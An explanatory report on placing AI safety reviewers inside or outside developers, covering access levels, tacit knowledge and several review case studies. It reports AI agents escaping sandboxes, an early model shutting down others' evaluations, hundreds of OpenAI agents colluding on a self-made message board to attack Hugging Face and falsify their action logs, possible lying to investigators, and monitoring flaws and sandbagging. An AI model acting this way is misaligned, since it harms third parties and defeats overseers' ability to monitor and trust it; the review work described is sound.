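# Placing AI safety review inside or outside the developing organization

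## What is AI safety review, and where can the reviewers sit?

AI safety review means examining an AI system, or how a company builds and uses it, to judge whether it is safe enough for the next step, such as a training run, use by the company's own engineers, or release to the public. Most of the debate concerns large language models and the few companies that build the most capable ones, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These models learn from enormous amounts of text and can now write software and operate computers with little supervision. A model might help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, thieves might copy it, or it might do damage that nobody asked for.

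Reviewers can work for the company or for another organization. Those from another organization can test the model remotely or work in the company's offices. A reviewer's position affects what they can learn, how early they learn it and what they can do about it.

### One model, from training run to release

A system card is a developer's report on a new model and its test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, covers most of that model's path.

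Before training starts there is no model to test, so a reviewer can ask only about the company and its plans. The reviewer can ask how capable the model is expected to be, which results would lead the developer to stop, and whether the developer's security could prevent theft of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

Training then runs in two stages. The model first learns from a huge amount of material, in this case web pages, other datasets and text generated by other models. Further training shapes it into an assistant. During training, the developer saves copies of the model called checkpoints, which Anthropic calls snapshots. The developer also keeps variants, such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers measure what the model can do when it does not refuse.

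A reviewer can run evaluations from the first checkpoint on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of an AI system or of the organization that operates it. Typically, researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some evaluations measure skill, for instance in hacking or biology, and others look for bad conduct such as lying. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much from the results about settings other than the one tested.

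The next step is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. Besides the model itself, a reviewer now has to examine which systems it can reach, what it may do without permission, and who is monitoring it. A model can cause harm at this stage even if no customer has used it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a restricted environment during internal testing and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite the episode as a reason to make internal use among the highest priorities for review.

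Anthropic used to allow internal use of a model as soon as evaluations during training suggested that a checkpoint was ready. Mythos Preview looked so capable in training that the company added a 24-hour testing window before internal use. Staff from several teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests from the company's engineers and did some red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Security specialists pressed the model to steal its own weights, and it refused. The team found no sign of coherent hostile goals and recommended going ahead. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation, and internal use began on February 24.

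A few dozen significant incidents followed. When a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations that other people were running. In a test, another early version broke out of an isolated computer as instructed, then posted details of its method on public websites without being told to. Anthropic concedes that it caught none of the most worrying behavior in its 24-hour window. The tests could not imitate very long working sessions, the small group of testers could not match the variety of real use, and the short deadline focused attention on blatant failures.

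Review at release concerns who should get the model and with what protections. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic withheld it from general sale and offered it to selected partners for defensive work. Outside groups, including some government organizations, had also tested the model, and Anthropic used their results in its own risk assessment. The system card appeared on April 7, six weeks after internal use began. A reviewer who starts only at public release is therefore examining a model already in use. Review also needs to continue after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

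Evaluations and red-teaming produce evidence, and someone has to judge what it shows as a whole. One way to do this is with a safety case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. Safety cases suit review because a reader can challenge each step of the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such review. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its overseers. An outside team annotated the argument with "defeaters", objections that would undermine it if they held. The review process the paper recommends also includes checking the case against the standards for safety cases and reading the literature it relies on.

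An audit is broader than an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, and then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organization meets the relevant standards. An evaluator can report a score without giving that assurance.

### Why "inside or outside" is several questions

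Auditors have older terms for the reviewer's position, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the conventional definitions. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty such as a customer, or someone the counterparty hires, does the audit, typically to check compliance with the contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body takes on the specific job of auditing, usually under existing standards.

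Papers define these categories differently, so one engagement can carry four labels. In 2018, Facebook engaged a nonprofit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the human-rights impact of the company's entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues class this as a third-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines a third party as a body with no contract with the developer, which would make the nonprofit a second party. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, draw the line in the same place, though they describe a spectrum with gray areas. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls auditors "external" if the company hires them and "third-party" if it does not, as with regulators and journalists, so the nonprofit would be external. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts outside contractors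 as internal self-assessment if they lack robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a second-party auditor can be another team in the same company.

Each scheme picks out one fact about the reviewer, such as the contract or the employer, and lets it settle the matter. But several facts count, and they can vary separately:

- Who employs the reviewer, and who pays?
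- How much of the model, the training process, the records and the staff can the reviewer examine? This is the reviewer's access depth.
- When does the reviewer see it?
- To whom does the reviewer answer, and who decides the reviewer's pay and career? This is the reporting line.
- What may the reviewer publish, and what may the reviewer stop?

Raji and colleagues draw much the same moral from the confusion over names, and turn to the specific arrangements of each audit scheme.

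Four placements cover most arrangements now under discussion. An in-house reviewer works for the developer and reports to its management. An outside reviewer works outside the developer for another body, with whatever access the developer or the law grants. A seconded reviewer works inside the developer but is employed by and reports to an outside body. A delegated reviewer is employed by the developer but makes safety findings on a regulator's behalf, as Boeing engineers have done for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

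The word "embedded" can refer to two of these. A company can embed its own safety staff in the team that builds a product, and those people remain in-house reviewers. Charnock and colleagues use the word for independent evaluators who have access like an employee's and typically work on site. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI meant this kind of evaluator when they promised in 2026 to let evaluators in. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* applies the term "embedded assessors" to outside organizations, including Apollo Research and METR. "Seconded reviewer" is the unambiguous name for an outside reviewer who works inside the company.

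### One reviewer in four positions

In 2026, while working inside Anthropic, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR found a fault in the company's monitoring of its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. If one setting changed, the software would misclassify the agents' traffic and become much less likely to check it. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR described the fault as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Suppose a competent reviewer, Ines, could be placed in different positions inside or outside the developer.

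Ines is an in-house reviewer, so the developer pays her salary. She can read the monitoring code the week her colleagues write it and ask them what they meant by it, which gives her the earliest chance of noticing the fault. She then tells her manager, who can delay the repair unless the company has given her another way to raise the problem. She may publish only what the company allows. Any power she has to stop something also comes from the company, which can take it back. At Anthropic, the team that examined Mythos Preview made a recommendation, but research leadership had the decision.

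If Ines works at an outside testing organization, she gets a deadline and access to a checkpoint through an API, a connection that lets her send the model prompts and read its output. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the model Astra before its release and received four, NPR reports. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard in the field. But more time would not help Ines with this fault, because the monitoring system is not part of what she is testing. The developer cannot dismiss her, and although she cannot block a release, she can make it embarrassing by publishing her findings. Some outside evaluators publish their reports in full on their own websites, though a confidentiality agreement may narrow what she can say.

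As a seconded reviewer, Ines keeps her outside employer and gains a pass to the developer's building. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such arrangement, in which members of the nonprofit's staff work at OpenAI for six weeks and examine how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). Ines can find the fault this way, as METR did, but if her stay is short, she may leave before the next one appears. Her employer can publish her report, though the developer has a redaction right, which lets it remove defined kinds of information first. Charnock and colleagues want that right to be narrow, so that a company cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. They also list the people she could take an unresolved concern to: a senior employee responsible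 for safety, the board or another oversight body, or a government agency. Any of them can act on her warning, but she cannot make the decision herself.

The delegated Ines is again employed by the developer and sees what other employees see, when they see it, but her conclusion has legal weight. If the law requires a safety finding before release and the regulator has authorized her to make it, she can delay the model's release by declining to sign. Her findings go to the regulator, which can decide what to make public. She has more formal power than any other version of Ines, but she has to use it against the people who set her pay.

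### The basic trade-off

Reviewers inside the developing organization know more but are less independent than outside reviewers, who see less and see it later. Brundage and colleagues argue that a company's own statements may rest on good access but lack credibility to the rest of the world, while outsiders without a conflict of interest often lack the access to judge the risk.

There is evidence that internal reviewers can be silenced and that outside reviewers get little time. Raji and colleagues point to Google, which dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and to reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. SecureBio's four days is one example of the limited time outsiders get, and an executive at Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told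 NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Even so, Brundage and colleagues note that government institutes in Britain and the United States identified safety problems in pre-release tests, and that developers dealt with them before release.

The trade-off tends to hold, but a contract can weaken it. A reviewer with an outside employer doesn't have to work through an API, and secondment is an attempt to give such a reviewer more access. However, a reviewer who sees more secrets gives the developer more reason to supervise her work and control what she publishes. Access also doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will find problems. The Anthropic staff who examined Mythos Preview had the company's own tools and records of the model's real use, but only one day for the review.

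## What can a reviewer find at each level of access?

A reviewer's tests may miss a dangerous ability or make a model look more dangerous than it is. Better access makes both errors less likely, but the kind of access matters. A reviewer who can only query a model, however extensively, can't determine what it was trained on or what it is doing inside the company.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for deep access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, a reviewer sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access opens all of them. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues expanded these terms into a taxonomy that also covers the information a reviewer receives and the time allowed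 for the review.

### Questioning the model

Anyone with an account can query a released model and learn what it does for ordinary users. A dangerous answer is good evidence of a problem, but finding none is only weak evidence of safety, because the product's guardrails may hide what the model can do and limits on the number of requests may leave too few answers for reliable statistics. If a model gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 attempts on average, a reviewer who makes 1,000 independent attempts still has a 37% chance of never seeing one. Black-box access before release at least gives the reviewer a chance to find the fault in time. But Charnock and colleagues note that sampling cannot efficiently cover the range of possible prompts. It has also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that switch on behavior the model otherwise doesn't show.

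Testing a helpful-only version makes false reassurance less likely, because the reviewer can see what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The reviewer can see more if the developer also switches off the classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Running the same tests on the protected version shows how much the safeguards block, which helps the reviewer avoid the false alarm of treating every raw ability as a danger in the finished product.

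Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reviewer who can read it has a better chance of telling whether a model that failed a task lacked the knowledge, refused, or held back. The reasoning can also show that an alarming answer was an innocent mistake, so this access helps with both errors. It helps only as far as the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, so the taxonomy includes the developer's techniques for keeping reasoning faithful among the things a reviewer might need to know.

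### Changing the model and looking inside it

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then choosing one. A reviewer who can read those probabilities doesn't have to estimate them by running the model repeatedly. On a multiple-choice question, one reading can replace many samples. This reduces random noise, so the reviewer makes fewer errors in either direction.

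With fine-tuning access, a reviewer can also train the model on new examples to test which abilities survived safety training and how easily someone could restore them. If the model still can't do a task after determined fine-tuning, the reviewer has a firmer upper limit on its abilities. These tests matter most for models that customers can fine-tune or download.

A reviewer with access to the weights and activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt) can look for behavior that no prompt has triggered yet. The reviewer can use gradients, which measure how a slight change to the input or a weight would change the output, to search for prompts that defeat the safeguards. They can also train a simple detector to recognize internal patterns associated with behavior such as lying, or alter the activations and watch what the model does. These methods can help expose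 sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

The evidence for white-box methods comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The methods should work on closed models too, but it is still unclear how much they would add to a review at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Data, code, documents and staff

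Access to training data helps a reviewer tell reasoning from memory. Researchers who tested GPT-4 showed that it could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that the drawing is less impressive if the training data may have included many like it, and an online forum had collected TikZ pictures of animals. A reviewer who can search the data is less likely to raise a false alarm by mistaking recall for a general ability. The reviewer can also find dangerous subjects in the data that the tests should cover.

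Records of model versions let a reviewer check whether the model under review is the one customers get. Without them, a developer could submit one version for review and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier. This is one of the easiest protections against false reassurance, and it would disclose nothing about how the model works.

With code and usage records, a reviewer can examine the systems around a model as well as the model itself. METR's *Updates* page reports that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a broader study that used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies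 used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

Internal documents and interviews let a reviewer examine whether the company does what it claims and whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. For example, Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates might reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested. Full test transcripts can help a reviewer decide between that explanation and genuine honesty. Staff can explain what a record means or why a team dropped an experiment, though they also know things they can't put into words.

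Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that treats one part of the system as if it were the whole. A model might pass every test while the company's poor security leaves its weights open to theft. Concluding from those tests that the whole system is safe would be an abstraction error, and more tests of the model will not correct it.

### From access to assurance

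Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels. They designed the levels to define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and answers, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, visible reasoning, filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters |
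| Information | Outline of training topics, the model's standing instructions and tools, safeguards, statements about internal tests | Adds detailed test methods and non-public settings | Adds a detailed breakdown of training data, full test reports and transcripts, employees' access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

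Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not get even the lowest level of access. More access on one row of the table doesn't make up for too little on another. A reviewer with every internal document but only four days will not read most of them, and one with the complete training data may still miss a backdoor that only white-box methods would find. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer Level 2 today without serious security risks.

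Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a reader can place in the reviewer's conclusion rather than what access the reviewer receives. At the lower levels, the reviewer relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the reviewer sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines more of the organization.

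At Level 4, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. Nobody can yet reach Level 3 or Level 4, and the paper calls for research to make both feasible. A reviewer can be high on one of the two scales and low on the other. For example, a reviewer might hold the model's weights and still have only the company's word that it uses them.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic, seen from inside and outside

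METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lets readers compare what insiders and outsiders can learn about the same question. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to build AI. If AI greatly accelerates its own development, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

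METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's summary of the data, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, lists test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews.

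Anthropic kept some particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and in a few cases declined to provide information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR also neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore had much more access to records and staff than to the models themselves.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

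An outsider could already have found a reported speed-up of 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's explanation that its own figure, 1.9, was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the width of the interval, but the unreleased models also affected the interpretation. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

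Inside access helped METR more with the explanation than with the estimate. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it did not have much confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Those changes are a good argument for deep access, and also a reason to distrust any conclusion a reviewer reaches halfway through.

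The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The index also favors tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger. But METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently increased again.

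The insiders' own impressions were not much help either. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. An employee can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait as long as before for the training run.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered the detailed description of METR's data and, according to thezvi, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still state its broad conclusions, disclose the redactions and tell readers which findings depended on the redacted material.

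Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying.

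This defense has some merit, but it means the public can best check the parts of the study where inside access added least. An outsider can compare the 1.9 figure with scores from released models, but has little evidence for testing the claims about causes and bottlenecks. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Full publication would still have left some questions open, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

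### What METR gained from Anthropic's unredacted risk reports

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the danger from its models is low enough, and METR has reviewed several of them with access to non-public material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the first, a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions of their own accord that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic put the risk at "very low but not negligible". METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could compare what Anthropic knew with what the public would read, but it expected that its methods would not hold up against a developer who set out to game the review.

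In March 2026, METR did another review, this time for Claude Opus 4.6 (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*), and also had access to the unredacted report. It found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places. Someone with only the public version could not have judged the parts that Anthropic had removed.

The May 2026 review was more critical. METR did not think that Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing. Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. A careful outsider with the details of the survey could have raised most of these objections. METR's *Updated Review of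 "Risks from automated R&D" section* considers what the original report's evidence would have supported by itself, which helps to separate the value of extra material from the value of a second opinion.

The clearest gain came from the August 2026 report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but also that the company might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In November, it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's public statement may have been literally defensible, but it gave false reassurance, which METR could correct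 only because it had read both versions.

### The costs of depth

Every level of access gives the reviewer something that a thief or competitor would want. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version for a cyberattack, and records of successful attacks on the safeguards would help anyone who stole the records. With white-box access, someone may be able to use activations and gradients to reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even the weights. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

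Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the reviewer work through a restricted connection, or invite the reviewer to its offices. Temporary accounts, activity logs, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements already protect secrets in other industries. These measures take staff time, which companies may be short of just before a release.

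The reviewer needs protection too. In 2026 attackers stole a key METR used to access public models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR gives each non-public model an animal codename and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's output. In its confidentiality policy, METR tells staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information, and warns that even confirming a lack of access can reveal something. These rules are sensible, but they make a knowledgeable reviewer more guarded in public debate.

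Evaluators, like developers, have information they want to keep private. Bucknall and colleagues describe each party as having one set of facts it wants to hide and another it needs from the other side. A privacy problem exists if the evaluator needs something the developer wants to hide, and it becomes mutual if the developer also needs something the evaluator wants to hide. For instance, the developer will want to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, and the easiest way to find out is to watch the tests.

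A developer who sees the test questions could train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would then mean little. Even knowing only the test method may be enough to game the results. Volkswagen's software recognized the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and weakened the pollution controls when no test was under way. An AI developer wouldn't need to build such a detector, since it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the model throughout.

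Testing through the developer's API doesn't solve this problem, because the developer can log every prompt. Some companies offer not to keep the data, but it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify that they hadn't. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Seconding a reviewer to the developer's offices can show the reviewer more of the company, but it doesn't keep the tests private if they still run on the developer's machines, and it can make them easier for the company to see.

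Secrecy about tests can also make them less effective. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said that it could have helped the evaluators find worrying behavior if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and accept that they will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knows. They suggest a trusted intermediary who can see both sides, or hardware that runs a test while hiding the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. One demonstration of such hardware had to reveal the model's architecture and could run only benchmarks. For now, most outside evaluation is voluntary, and a developer who dislikes an evaluator's privacy terms can decline the evaluation.

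## What does an outsider miss even with every document?

An outside reviewer who had every document in a developer's files would still lack some of what its employees know, because people learn things at work that they never write down and sometimes couldn't. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi first put forward the idea of tacit knowledge, as Collins (2000) notes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definition of it as knowledge that hasn't been put into words and perhaps can't be. They contrast it with explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols and so passed on in a document.

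Even school algebra depends on tacit knowledge. A teacher can state the rule for moving a term across an equation, but no list of rules covers every occasion on which two *x*'s mean the same thing. The sociologist Harry Collins gave this example and later looked for tacit knowledge in physics laboratories.

### Laser builders and bomb designers

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building a new gas laser spread from the Canadian defense laboratory that invented it. In 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later staff at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was already considerable. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or exchanged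 staff with them. Twice he heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had "all the particulars" but had never built one.

Collins later gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A circuit diagram shows that a wire joins a capacitor to an electrode, but not how long the wire may be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the wire would be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

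Often the hosts couldn't have warned their visitors, because they didn't know which features mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossible. Another group filed the shapes roughly by hand and an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked.

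Some of the silence was deliberate. Scientists who saw other laboratories as competitors answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. The early articles also served mainly to claim priority, so their failure is weaker evidence about the limits of writing. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, but one laboratory still began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins cautioned that a new, experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well.

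In his later case, Western laboratories needed about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire crystals, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge. A Glasgow group succeeded after exchanging visits with the Moscow team, and the two groups had to trust each other before the knowledge could pass between them.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the argument to nuclear weapons design, where the stakes are much higher. The study, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that even their best computer programs only approximated an explosion, so someone had to judge which results to trust. A newcomer with the right training in physics needed about five years to become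 useful. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up.

The first attempts to copy the American atomic bomb support the same conclusion. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of an American bomb, but Soviet scientists still took four years to build their version, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, yet its attempt at a copy took five years and ended in a different design.

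This evidence has weaknesses, several of which MacKenzie and Spinardi concede. Some of the designers' testimony came from a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress what only experience could teach. Both countries also had to create an industry to produce the bomb's materials, so the delays don't measure tacit knowledge alone. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts an American experiment in which three young physicists, with no weapons experience and only unclassified material, set out to design a credible weapon. Documents can evidently take a capable outsider a long way, though the three didn't have to build the bomb.

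### What nobody writes down about a model

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a laser built to the same plan might not work at all, whereas a developer can copy a checkpoint exactly, so a reviewer can work with the same model as the staff. The reviewer still has difficulty deciding what to test and how to interpret the results.

Suppose a training run behaved oddly in its second week and the engineers restarted it from an earlier checkpoint. The log would record the restart, but it might not record that two of them still suspect the model learned to exploit a flaw in its scoring. The same engineers may have stopped trusting one of their dashboard measures months ago, while a new reviewer treats it as the best evidence available. An organization chart would show who runs the monitoring team, but perhaps not which engineer understands the part that keeps failing.

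The staff could write all of this down if someone asked, but knowing how to draw out a model's full ability is closer to tacit knowledge, which is hard to put in writing. The result of a test can depend on how the tester phrases the task, which tools the model gets, and which failures the tester retries. Someone who has spent months with a family of models develops a feel for these choices. An outsider without that experience may record a low score and conclude that the model is less dangerous than it is.

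A reviewer who lacks a fact often can't tell whether the developer withheld it, whether it is somewhere in the million pages the developer handed over, or whether an engineer knows it but never wrote it down. Collins's visitors had the same trouble, because hosts behaved the same way whether they were hiding something or didn't know it mattered.

The remedy depends on why the reviewer missed something. If the company is withholding information, the reviewer needs a right to it, agreed before the work starts, and a published note of anything the company still refuses to share. More time on site won't help. If there is too much to read, the reviewer needs more people, more time, better search tools and a staff member who can say where to look, because a broader right to documents would only add to the reading.

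Reviewers need to talk to staff to learn what nobody wrote down, and to learn skills such as drawing out a model's abilities, they need to work beside the people who have them. Reviewers therefore need to choose whom they talk to, and staff need to be able to answer without risking their jobs. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI will select which employees Apollo Research can speak with during its four months at the company. A condition like that lets the company withhold unwritten knowledge by keeping reviewers away from the employees who have it.

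### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators ran into each of these problems when they studied the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of their hacking skills. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research conducted the investigation and describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July and twice more in August, for a total of six days on site.

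They established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on a message board they had made themselves, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all small.

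The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Three people could not read all of that in six days, or even six months. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was also hard to check.

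The AI agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an attacking agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself supplied about 5% of the attacking agents, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had lied to them. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

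The team gained access to more transcripts as the investigation went on. For the first two visits it had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The team did not learn how OpenAI had chosen them until the second visit. After the team pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI ran a broader search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. By the end, the team believed it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

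The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had assembled the data. One of them mentioned that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from one another so readily. A reviewer could read every message on the board without learning that. The team could not pursue the question because the agreement with OpenAI put it outside the investigation.

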